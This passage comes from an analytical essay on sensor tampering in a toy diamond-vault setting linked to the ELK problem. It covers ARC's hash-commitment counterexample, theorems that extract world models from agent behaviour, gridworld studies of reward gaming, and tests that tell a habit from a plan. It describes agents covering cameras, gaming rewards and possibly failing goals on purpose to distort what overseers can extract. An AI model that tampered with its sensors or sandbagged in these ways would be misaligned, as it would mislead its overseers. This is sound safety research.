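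The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the ELK report, posted *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* in December 2021. In it, Christiano considers tampering that would be harder to undo, where reversing 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. Revealing the truth would take 10 steps after 200 steps of tampering, and 100 steps after 1,100. A planner that forecasts readings only 50 steps ahead could treat any tampering that lasted more than 600 steps as permanent, because reversing it would take too long for the real state to show up in the planner's forecasts.

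davidad also had an answer for tampering that really is permanent. If another AI guards the false feed so well that nothing will ever remove it, then the tampered state does merge with the good one. But the route there should pass through states from which slightly different actions would have produced obviously bizarre readings, so overseers could catch the plan earlier.

ARC's counterexample is an AI that first commits to a *hash* of its next 50,000 actions. A hash is a short string computed from a longer one, and it is practically impossible to find a different sequence of actions with the same hash. A device cuts the AI's power if its actions don't match the hash. Changing one action would therefore stop the AI instead of producing a strange picture, so no slightly different actions would reveal the plan. Christiano offers this only as a possibility, but it means that davidad's point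 can't guarantee that a model will distinguish the states along the whole route.

### How much the diamond is worth behind a photo

The photo in the original toy vault falls 1% of the time, so the diamond still affects the readings a little and the states can't be merged exactly. Rosas and colleagues note that merging states that are only nearly equal distorts the interface, and they leave approximate models to future work. In the toy vault, one can calculate how much this distortion reduces the planner's performance.

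Suppose the agent can both cover the lens and guard the diamond, an action we call BOTH. The diamond then survives with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, which affects the reading only if the photo falls. The expected reward of BOTH is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.997, against 0.995 for COVER.

An agent that ignores the diamond once the photo is up, and so doesn't guard it, loses 0.002 of expected reward. If guarding the diamond would lower expected reward by more than that, for example because it uses energy, even an agent that models the diamond perfectly will leave it unguarded.

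In general, if the photo falls with probability *f*, guarding adds 0.2*f*.

| Chance that the photo falls | COVER | BOTH | Gain from guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The incentive disappears as the tampering becomes perfect, and a small incentive is hard to learn from experience. An agent would have to try COVER and BOTH about 8,000 times each for the difference between them to reach twice its standard error. With no photo, about 46 tries each of WAIT and GUARD would be enough.

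A predictor trained only to forecast readings faces similarly weak pressure. Suppose half of the plans it is given lose the diamond, and it could work out which ones. With a clear lens, this would improve its forecast of the picture by one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. The improvement would be only about 0.005 bits with the photo up.

These figures are for a single reading, and a longer horizon can increase them a lot. Suppose the thief comes only once, at the start, the agent earns 1 for every step at which the camera shows a diamond, and a fallen photo stays down. By step *t*, the photo has fallen with probability 1 − 0.99^*t*, so guarding adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^*t*) to the expected reward at that step. This is 0.002 at the first step and about 0.127 at the hundredth, for a total of about 7.4 over the hundred steps. If the agent can instead put the photo back up after each fall,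 losing one step each time, guarding adds only 0.2 over the hundred steps. An agent that can repair its tampering therefore has much less reason to care what is behind the photo.

A penalty for being caught can also raise the incentive to guard. In the single-decision case, the owner might take away *L* points if the photo falls and reveals an empty vault. This happens with probability 0.005 under COVER and 0.003 under BOTH, so guarding is now worth 0.002 × (1 + *L*), or 0.102 with a penalty of 50 points.

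This has a limit, because GUARD alone still earns 0.7 and carries no penalty. Once the penalty exceeds 59 points, COVER is worse than GUARD, so tampering is worthwhile only if the agent also protects the diamond behind the photo. Above 99 points, BOTH is also worse than GUARD, and the agent does best to leave the camera alone.

The penalty has this effect only because it depends on the diamond. If the owner takes away the points whenever the photo falls, whether or not the vault is empty, COVER and BOTH each lose 0.01*L*, and guarding is again worth only 0.002. Tampering stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 30 points, but below that the agent has no more reason than before to keep track of the diamond.

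## Theorems that derive a world model from competent behaviour

A model can forecast every reading and still leave out the diamond behind a photo, so good forecasts alone don't show that an agent keeps track of the diamond. Several recent theorems start from a stronger premise, that an agent performs well across a wide range of tasks or conditions, and show that its behaviour then contains a model of its environment. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside, so they cover a trained network as well as an explicit planner. Their implications for tampering depend on the tasks, because an agent can be good at producing readings with a much smaller model than it needs to keep diamonds safe.

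People often cite an older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), as proof that every good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, object that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. An agent that chooses COVER in every state follows such a function, but the function contains very little information about the vault.

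### Competence under changed conditions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible. A *distributional shift* is a change to the environment, such as fixing a variable at one value. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Shifts can be mixed, so that one happens with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*.

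Their theorem mainly assumes that the agent has low regret under every such shift and mixture, that its decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that determine its utility, and that no single decision is best in every environment. Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the utility function can work out from the agent's choices which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the utility. If the regret is zero, the recovered model is exact. If the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and the model may miss some weak causal links but never contains a false one.

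The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the utility whatever happens, an agent must account for how the direct causes of utility affect it, what affects those causes in turn and how, and so on. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment. To make good decisions there without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

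Tampering breaks the second assumption, because putting up a photo changes the environment. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that it does. In the toy vault we can also avoid the problem by describing the vault with facts that don't depend on the agent's choice: whether a photo would stay up (probability 0.99), whether an unguarded diamond would survive (0.5), and whether a guarded one would (0.7). The agent's choice then determines only which of these facts affect its reward.

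The proof works by finding the mixture at which the agent changes its mind. Take two shifts:

- Under shift A, the diamond is sure to vanish, guarded or not. COVER earns 0.99 and GUARD earns 0.
- Under shift B, the photo is sure to fall, an unguarded diamond is sure to vanish and a guarded one is sure to survive. COVER earns 0 and GUARD earns 1.

If A happens with probability *q* and B otherwise, COVER earns 0.99*q* and GUARD earns 1 − *q*. As *q* rises, an optimal agent switches from GUARD to COVER when these are equal, at *q* = 1/1.99, or about 0.5025. An observer who doesn't know how well photos stay up can recover the 0.99 by raising *q* until the agent switches and then calculating (1 − *q*)/*q*.

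The same method can recover a fact about the diamond, even though the reward depends only on the screen. Suppose shift A instead makes the photo certain to fall and a guarded diamond certain to vanish, while an unguarded diamond survives with probability 0.5. COVER then earns 0.5, and the agent abandons GUARD at *q* = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667. So competence under shifts can force a reading-maximiser to model the diamond, provided some shifts expose the diamond to the camera.

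No shift of this kind reveals the probability *b* that the diamond survives while the photo stays up. In the toy vault *b* is 0.5, but it could be lower, perhaps because thieves take their time when they notice that the camera is blocked. The screen shows a diamond whatever *b* is, so *b* doesn't affect the reward, and Richens and Everitt's method recovers only what affects the reward. If the reward depended on the diamond itself, a shift that kept the photo up and made every other action lose the diamond would give COVER an expected reward of *b*. If that shift were mixed with shift B, the agent would switch at 1/(1 + *b*), so we could calculate *b* from the switching point.

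Richens and Everitt state their theorem for "almost all" environments, because effects can sometimes cancel out exactly. In one of their examples, a variable changes the spread of a later variable but not its average, so it never affects the best decision. Such exact cases have zero probability if an environment's parameters are chosen at random. But perfect tampering is also an exact case, since the diamond then has no effect on the reading, and an agent trying to control the reading has a reason to produce it, so it can't be dismissed as a coincidence.

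### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the complete state at every step.

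A simple goal is to be in one of certain states now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of simple goals, or a choice between several sequences, and the *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

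|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model in its policy if it keeps to that rate for very deep goals.

To apply this to the toy vault, suppose that every night the owner clears the lens and replaces the diamond if it is missing, so that every state can come round again. Suppose also, for now, that the agent can see behind the photo. An observer wants to know the probability that COVER leaves the photo up and the diamond gone, which is 0.495. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

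- take COVER first, as a signal, and then use COVER ten more times, with this outcome *at most k* times
- take WAIT first, as a signal, and then use COVER ten times, with this outcome *more than k* times.

The agent's first action commits it to one alternative and so shows which one it treats as more likely. The observer repeats the question for different values of *k*.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | First action of an optimal agent |
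|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.82 | WAIT |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.61 | WAIT |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | COVER |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.16 | COVER |

The switch comes at *k* = 5, so the recipe of Richens and colleagues gives an estimate of (5 − 0.5)/10 = 0.45. This goal has depth 21, with one step for the signal and two for each of the 10 tries. For an optimal agent, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 0.158. With 1,000 tries, the switch comes at *k* = 495, the estimate is 0.4945 and the bound falls to 0.016.

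The switching point is less precise when the agent is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.4, the agent could already choose COVER at *k* = 4, because 0.39 is more than 60% of 0.61. It couldn't choose COVER at *k* = 3 and would have to at *k* = 5, so the observer would still learn something.

Repeating the procedure for the other three outcomes of COVER would give the joint distribution over the photo and the diamond, including the row that represents the gap. However, Richens and colleagues note that their bound does little to constrain the relative size of rare probabilities. In ten tries, the best answers are the same whether the photo falls 1% of the time or never, so an agent that treated the photo as permanent would do just as well.

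The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes irreversible tampering. Once a permanent photo covers the lens, the agent can't return to a state where it is clear, so the theorem no longer applies. In this same case, a model can merge "diamond there" with "diamond gone".

The agent in the original toy vault makes only one decision, so it falls outside the theorem for another reason. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals for the very next step, even an optimal policy puts no bounds on any single transition probability. When the agent chooses COVER, an observer learns that COVER is at least as likely as the other actions to produce a good reading, but not how likely it is to do so.

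An experiment also tested the extraction procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from behaviour, but it doesn't show that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

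Achieving many goals also requires less causal knowledge than succeeding under many shifts. With a clear lens, the diamond and its picture always agree. An agent could achieve every goal by knowing how often each combination of the two occurs, without knowing which one causes the other. It would need to know that if someone unplugged the monitor. Richens and colleagues make this point for any two variables that change at the same time.

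### Agents that cannot see the whole state

An agent that observes the full state of the world doesn't depend on a camera, so assuming full observation removes most of what makes tampering interesting. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops that assumption and also allows agents that choose randomly between actions.

Random choice makes the estimate worse. For *n* tries, Cifuentes proves

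|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

The failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose its first action by tossing a fair coin. It would always have at least half the best chance of success, and the observer would learn nothing from its choice. In the example above, with 1,000 tries, the guaranteed error rises from 0.016 to 0.020 for an optimal agent, and from 0.020 to 0.032 for one with a failure rate of 0.4.

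The same bound holds when the agent sees only observations, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the agent can move at random after the signal and, with no time limit, will eventually be in the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. Only the first decision, choosing the likelier alternative, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

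Suppose the toy vault's agent sees only the screen and gets the same goal about diamonds that vanish behind the photo. To choose well, it must still switch at *k* = 5. It may succeed without ever finding out that it has, because the goal refers to the real state, which the agent can't see.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for agents that see everything and don't choose at random. The observer replaces counting outcomes with a choice between getting one result several times in a row and getting the opposite result several times in a row. For example, suppose the photo has a 1% chance of falling. The agent can aim for one fall at the first try, which has probability 0.01, or for the photo to stay up *m* times in a row, which has probability 0.99^*m*. It should prefer the second goal until *m* reaches 459, and an observer can calculate the 1% from that switch. With these goals the error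 shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, while the general bounds for counting shrink only as 1/√*n*. The agent also has to be competent at far fewer goals.

### Goals about readings and goals about the diamond

Cifuentes' result for partial observation covers goals about the real state. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. For example, when every state produces the same observation, the best policy doesn't depend on the world's probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover in general, but the toy vault is simple enough to work out.

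Because the owner resets the vault every night, each day's reading depends only on that day's action. We can therefore treat the readings as the states and apply the theorem of Richens and colleagues. If an agent is competent at multi-step goals about readings, we can recover 0.5 for WAIT, 0.7 for GUARD and 0.995 for COVER from its policy. This is the table used earlier as an example of a planner with no camera in its model. Goyal and Yadav prove a more general result in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They show that an agent that sees only part of the state and can start again must encode a model of how its *observations* behave if it is optimal for enough goals.

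Goals about readings can't reveal any more than this about the diamond behind the photo. A second vault shows why. It is identical to the toy vault if the photo falls, but if the photo stays up, the thief always takes the diamond.

| After COVER | Toy vault | Second vault |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows a diamond | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Photo up and diamond gone | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Diamond there, given a diamond on the screen | 0.503 | 0.005 |

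For any goal about readings, a given policy has the same chance of success in one vault as in the other. A policy that is optimal for such a goal in one vault is therefore also optimal in the other, so no amount of questioning about readings could show which vault the agent is in.

A goal about the diamond does distinguish the two vaults. Over ten uses of COVER, the chance that at most seven leave the diamond gone behind the photo is about 0.95 in the toy vault and about 0.0001 in the second. An agent competent at such goals in both vaults must therefore behave differently in each.

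If the agent has to use the camera to find out about the diamond, it also needs a model of the camera to pursue goals about the diamond competently. Suppose it must raise an alarm at the end of the day whenever the diamond is probably gone, and the screen shows a diamond. After WAIT or GUARD, it should stay quiet. After COVER, it should raise the alarm in the second vault, where the diamond is almost certainly missing despite the picture. To do this reliably, it must account for how little the picture reveals after COVER and how likely the diamond is to remain in the vault while the photo covers the camera. An agent that pursued its goals without looking at the screen wouldn't need to know about the camera.

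The theorems support the strong conclusion, that the agent tracks the real state during tampering, only if they assume that the agent is competent at goals about the real state. That is a lot to assume of an agent trained on readings. After COVER, the two vaults would give it the same readings and therefore the same rewards, so training could give it no reason to behave differently in them. It might still apply what it learned about thieves while the lens was clear to the diamond behind the photo, but the theorems don't guarantee this. The assumption is more plausible for the weather agent of Friedl and colleagues when its reward depends on the real wind.

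Overseers would also have trouble confirming the assumption. They can count how often an agent achieves a goal about the screen, but they would have to look behind the photo to count how often it keeps a hidden diamond. If an agent could predict the diamond's fate but deliberately failed at goals about the diamond, it would no longer meet the theorem's conditions, and the extracted numbers could be wrong.

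Richens and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite Christiano and colleagues' ELK report on the difficulty of inspecting an agent that knows more about the world than its supervisor. They suggest that their own theorem points to a solution because it guarantees that one can extract a world model from any sufficiently capable agent. The guarantee holds in a fully observed environment, but they acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables when it sees only part of the state. The diamond behind a photo is one such variable, and Cifuentes' extension covers it only for agents already competent at goals about it.

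### A model in the policy

In these theorems, the world model is information that an observer can recover from how the agent acts when given different goals or exposed to different shifts. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

This kind of representation can be very weak. Suppose, as an extreme case, an agent has a long list of goals with the right first action beside each. For the ten-try question about COVER, the listed action is WAIT for *k* up to 4 and COVER from 5 onwards. The observer's procedure still works and returns 0.45, but no entry contains that number and the agent never uses it. The number describes a pattern across many entries, and the observer has to know which ones to compare.

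The information is decodable, in the terms used earlier, but from the agent's choices rather than from the network's activations, which a linear probe reads. Richens and colleagues count it as an advantage that the procedure needs no access to the network's internals, is the same for every agent, and involves no training, which reduces the risk that the decoder itself has learned the answer. They also point out that the policy depends on the activations, so the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode the world model somehow. But this doesn't show where the model is encoded or whether a simple probe could find it.

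The agent needn't *use* the information in its policy either. The agent with the list has no internal variable that represents the probability and could be altered to change its choices. Altering the entry for *k* = 5 would change its answer to that question only.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses the agent's internal state more directly. It concerns agents that bet on what will follow from given actions and whose regret is low on average, though not necessarily for every goal. If enough of the bets have a clearly better side, the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for different bets, although the result doesn't identify a particular variable for each fact. The result again depends on the choice of bets. If all of them concern readings, the memory needn't distinguish two histories that lead to the same future readings. If the diamond affects the readings only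 through a 1% chance that the photo falls, it will give few bets a clearly better side.

### A controller that clamps its own sensor

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, 1976) presents a related result that does put a model inside the controller. The result applies to linear systems with a disturbance of a known type, such as a constant push or a regular oscillation. To keep driving the error to zero even when the system's parameters change slightly, the controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

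For example, suppose a heater must keep a room at a target temperature *r*. The room's temperature is *y* = *u* + *d*, where *u* is the heater's contribution and *d* is a constant but unknown effect of the weather, so the error is *e* = *r* − *y*. If the heater's output is proportional to the error, *u* = *Ke*, the error settles at (*r* − *d*)/(1 + *K*), which is zero only if *r* = *d*. If the output instead grows with the accumulated error, it stops changing only when *e* = 0, at which point *u* = *r* − *d*. The accumulator holds a constant output when its input is zero, and in this sense it models a constant disturbance. To cancel a daily rise and fall in temperature, the controller would need a component that can oscillate with the same period.

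Francis and Wonham weren't writing about sensor tampering, so applying their principle to it extends their result. Suppose the controller can clamp its thermometer at *r*. The measured error is then *r* − *r* = 0 whatever the weather. A controller with no accumulator would also keep the measured error at zero, so a model of the disturbance is no longer needed for that. The true error is still *r* − *u* − *d*, and the room can be at any temperature.

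If something keeps pushing the clamp out of place, however, that push is a new disturbance. To hold the reading exactly at *r* against a constant push, the controller would need an accumulator for the push, but it still wouldn't need one for the weather.

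## Tampering learned as a habit

An agent can also learn to tamper without predicting any reading. If it tampers by chance and gets a reward, a learning rule that makes rewarded actions more likely will make it more likely to tamper again.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, is one such rule. In the toy vault, the agent keeps one number Q for each action, which is its estimate of the reward that follows. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it updates that number:

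Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

The estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, r. This fraction is the learning rate. In tasks with several steps, r also includes the best estimate available at the next step.

Suppose GUARD's estimate has settled at its average reward of 0.7, and the agent has never tried COVER, whose estimate is 0. If every COVER earns 1, its estimate after *n* tries is 1 − 0.9^*n*. The estimate is 0.1 after the first try, 0.686 after the eleventh and 0.718 after the twelfth, so from then on the agent prefers COVER. The chance that the first twelve tries all earn 1 is 0.995^12, or about 94%. If the agent acts at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate, it tries COVER about once in 30 trials, so the switch takes about 360 trials.

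The finished table has one number per action, roughly 0.5, 0.7 and 0.995, and each is a running average of past reward. The table has no entry for a photo, a diamond or what the camera shows. The same numbers appear in the planner's table of forecasts, where they are the chances that the camera shows a diamond.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without the estimates. After each COVER, they change COVER's log-probability in proportion to r − b, where r is the reward and b is the average reward.

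An agent trained in this way may still represent the gap between readings and reality. A table of three numbers can't store that information, but a neural network can, and training can lead it to do so. In the earlier case, the thief comes only once, the agent earns 1 for each of 100 steps at which the camera shows a diamond, and a fallen photo stays down. The agent will earn 100 if the diamond is still behind the photo, but if the diamond is gone, it can expect 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^100, or about 62.8. If the camera filmed the theft before the photo went up, a network with a memory has to distinguish these two cases to estimate its future reward correctly. The network would then carry information about the gap without working out the consequences of an action.

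### Three experiments in gridworlds

The published experiment closest to the toy vault has a cleaning robot in place of the guard. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, put the robot on a board of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt raises the count as much as removing it does. Osei trained a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of the table of estimates. The reward was the change in the sensor's count plus a small bonus for moving towards the robot's next target. After 500 episodes the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and had delivered no dirt to the bin.

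This network receives the state of every square as input, with different codes for clean floor and covered dirt, so a probe would almost certainly find the difference in the network's early layers. But once dirt is covered, it stays covered and counts the same as clean floor, so using the difference wouldn't earn the network more reward. Osei reports what the robot did but doesn't test what the network encodes.

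Two studies from November 2026 involve tampering with a reward signal instead of a camera. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the reward from needs at each step is the fall in the sum of their squares. That sum starts at 0.75 and can't go below 0, so an agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode. Some of the agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero.

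The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, they learned the task in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it.

Metoyer prefers the more cautious description that the agents failed to learn the task, although their behavior looks like a habit of tampering. Their choices stayed close to random. An agent choosing among its seven actions with equal probability would reset its needs on 14.3% of steps. By the end of training on the first task, the typical rate was 6.1% or 9.6% when the needs grew slowly, and 18.9% or 27% when they grew fast. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an agent pressing at random already collects most of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare one for reaching the goal.

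But reward affected how often the agents pressed. In one of the fast-growth settings, the typical pressing rate was 71% after 200,000 steps and later fell to 27%. Pressing again right after a reset earns almost no reward, so the agents may have been learning when to press.

A planner that knew the rules would have done better than the trained agents. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, resetting once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46, about twice what the agents typically earned. A penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for the agents to learn the task in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 was enough in only 3 of 20.

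Metoyer's (2026) follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a search algorithm to design the needs, choosing those that best helped agents learn two tasks. The search did not include a reset action. When Metoyer then added a free one and trained new agents on the key-and-door task, successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, and the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. In the last tenth of training, these agents reset their needs on 7.9% of steps, again less often than chance.

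So the two studies are good evidence that a free way to tamper can ruin training, but weaker evidence that reward builds a strong habit of using it. Metoyer doesn't report probing the networks in either study. In the first, the networks receive the levels of the three needs as inputs. Only a reset can bring all three to exactly zero at once, because picking something up and opening a door take separate steps and a relieved need starts growing again immediately. An observer could therefore detect a reset from the inputs alone, so detecting one would reveal nothing about what the network had learned.

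### Does the robot believe it has succeeded?

As mentioned earlier, davidad would probably describe a robot that learns to tamper without a predictive model as believing that things have gone well.

The robot's behaviour gives this some support. After covering the lens, it does nothing more to protect the diamond, as it would if it thought the diamond was safe. We often attribute beliefs to animals on similar grounds, without knowing how their brains produce the behaviour. In his exchange with Christiano, davidad also argued that a model that treats a faked scene exactly like the real one works the same way as a model that believes the two are the same.

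Alternatively, the robot may have no belief on the matter. COVER's entry of 0.995 in the Q-table fits "the diamond is safe" no better than it fits "the camera shows a diamond", "the owner is pleased" or just "reward follows". For the entry to be a belief about the diamond, it should affect what the agent does in other situations where the diamond matters. An agent that believed COVER kept the diamond safe would look on the pedestal if its owner asked it to fetch the diamond, and would accept a bet that the diamond was there, but the Q-table doesn't determine whether the robot would do either.

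For the toy vault the second view seems better, because davidad's description refers to a diamond, which nothing in the system represents. A robot with a large network might be different. Suppose it has an internal signal that normally means "diamond present", and this signal guides how it fetches, guards and counts diamonds. If a photo of a diamond also switches the signal on, "it believes the diamond is there" is a reasonable description that predicts what the robot will do next. Finding out whether a robot has such a signal would require experiments on its network.

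On either view, the robot has no knowledge of the gap to extract. If davidad is right, an honest report would be that the diamond is safe, and if he is wrong, the robot has nothing to report about the diamond.

### Telling a habit from a plan

One common test for habit is to make the reward less desirable. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes how this works with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters pair the pellets with an injection that makes the rat sick, without letting it press the lever. They then return the lever but deliver no pellets. If the rat presses as much as before, even though it would refuse the pellets, it is pressing from habit.

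The owner of the toy vault could run the same test by teaching the agent, away from the vault, that pictures of a diamond now earn nothing and pictures of an empty vault earn 1. A planner with the table of forecasts would switch to WAIT, which gives the best chance of an empty picture. The Q-learner would keep choosing COVER, because its table doesn't connect COVER with pictures. The owner would have to withhold rewards during the test, as the experimenters do with the rats. Otherwise COVER's estimate would fall below 0.7 after four unrewarded tries, and the Q-learner would change its behaviour too.

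This test shows whether the agent's choice depends on a forecast of the *reading*, but it can't show whether the agent has a model of the camera, since the planner with only a table of forecasts also passes. To test for a model of the camera, the owner has to change the camera.

Rats in mazes again provide a precedent. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments with a maze shaped like a plus sign. During training, a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so it may have learned either to turn right or to go to the west arm. The experimenters then start it in the south arm. A rat that learned the turn goes right, into the east arm, while a rat that learned the place goes left, into the west arm. Rats can do either, depending partly on how much training they have had and what they can see around the maze.

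An owner could also move the camera to the opposite wall. An agent with a fixed habit would hang its photo where the lens used to be, while an agent with a model of the camera would take the photo to the new position. Switching the camera to infrared would be a similar test. The most demanding test is to offer a new way to tamper and see whether the agent gets it right the first time. For example, the owner could provide five unfamiliar objects, only one of which would produce a convincing picture. An agent choosing at random would pick the right one 20% of the time, and would succeed with three different sets in a row less than 1% of the time.

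| What the agent has | Diamond pictures stop paying | Camera switches to infrared | Five unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | Still chooses COVER | Still chooses COVER | Picks at random |
| Table of forecasts | Switches to WAIT | Still chooses COVER | Picks at random |
| Model of the camera | Switches to WAIT | Switches to GUARD | Can pick the right one |

These tests are harder to interpret because a habit can respond to what the agent sees. A robot that trained with the camera in a hundred different positions may have learned to hang the photo wherever the lens is. It would then pass the moved-camera test without making any forecast. The test has to make a change outside the range the agent met in training, and an overseer may not know that range.

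A planner can also look like a habitual agent. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues trained 107 students for either one or three days to press keys for money, then made one of the outcomes cost them money. The extra training had no effect on how habitual the students seemed, and most adjusted their behaviour. Those who kept pressing tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had worked less well. An agent that keeps choosing COVER after diamond pictures stop paying might likewise be a planner that hasn't registered the change.

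An overseer might also make the opposite mistake and take a disrupted habit for foresight. Bouton reports that a rat's habits weaken when it moves to a different cage, because they depend on cues in the old one. Similarly, a habitual agent may stop tampering if moving the camera removes its cue, even if it didn't foresee that tampering would fail. What the agent does next is therefore more informative than whether it stops. A planner should switch to something that works, but there is no reason to expect this from an agent whose habit was disrupted.

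### Can a habit be deliberate?

A fixed habit of covering the camera fails the behavioural test for intention that Ward and colleagues propose, as explained earlier. Their main definition depends on the agent's own causal model. For that definition, they adopt a requirement from Hal Ashton's work on intent in algorithms that an agent must foresee a result as possible, though not necessarily as likely, to intend it.

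The Q-table contains no causal model in the ordinary sense. At most, we could represent it as a single arrow from action to reward. On this reading, the agent intends the reward but not the picture that produces it, so it doesn't tamper deliberately, unlike the planner with the table of forecasts.

The behavioural test is less clear for an agent that is still learning. Suppose the effort of COVER reduces its reward by 0.1, but COVER is still the best action. The owner then rigs the screen to show a diamond whatever happens, so GUARD now yields 1 and COVER only 0.9. A planner that knows about the rigging switches to GUARD immediately, and an agent with a Q-table that no longer updates never switches. A Q-learner that is still updating has to try GUARD about 11 times before its estimate of GUARD's value rises from 0.7 to above 0.9. At one such try in 30 trials, this takes about 330 trials,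 so whether an observer sees the agent adapt depends on how long they watch.

Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree when an agent acts optimally under every change to its environment and departs from its default behaviour only if it gains by doing so. A slow learner doesn't meet the first condition. They also describe a case in which the behavioural test is hard to interpret even when applied to a capable system. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Similarly, a rigged screen could change more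 than the outcome it is meant to guarantee, for example by removing the cue that sets off a habit.

So habitual tampering is probably not deliberate, at least in simple agents. An argument about deliberate tampering therefore doesn't apply to them, although their tampering misleads the owner just as badly.

### What habit can't do

A habit can form only if the agent first comes across the tampering, which is easy with one decision and three actions. But if the tampering takes ten steps with three options each, and only the complete sequence is rewarded, a random attempt has a 1 in 59,049 chance of success. The first success changes only the estimate for the last step, so the agent needs more successes before the reward influences the earlier steps.

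Even in Osei's small gridworld, the robot found so little reward by exploring at random that it needed the bonus for moving towards the dirt. Once there, it could throw a rug over the dirt in one action, while honest cleaning meant picking the dirt up, carrying it to the bin and dropping it. To get a robot that cleaned honestly, Osei had to penalise the tampering and train the robot on 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. Learning by trial and error therefore favours tampering where it is the shorter route, but is less likely to produce tampering that takes many intricate steps.

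Intermediate rewards can get around this limit. If the photo comes in ten strips and each strip makes the picture slightly more convincing to the judge, the agent can learn to put up one strip at a time, without having to complete all ten steps by luck. An overseer who sees a long tampering sequence should therefore ask whether its parts would have been rewarded on their own before concluding that the agent planned it.

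This kind of learner also responds only to penalties it has experienced. Suppose the owner warns that an agent whose photo falls and reveals an empty vault will lose 1,000 points. A planner that takes the warning into account won't choose COVER. The Q-learner can't use the warning, and COVER leads to the penalty only once in 200 tries on average, so the habit will usually form long before the first penalty, however large that penalty is.

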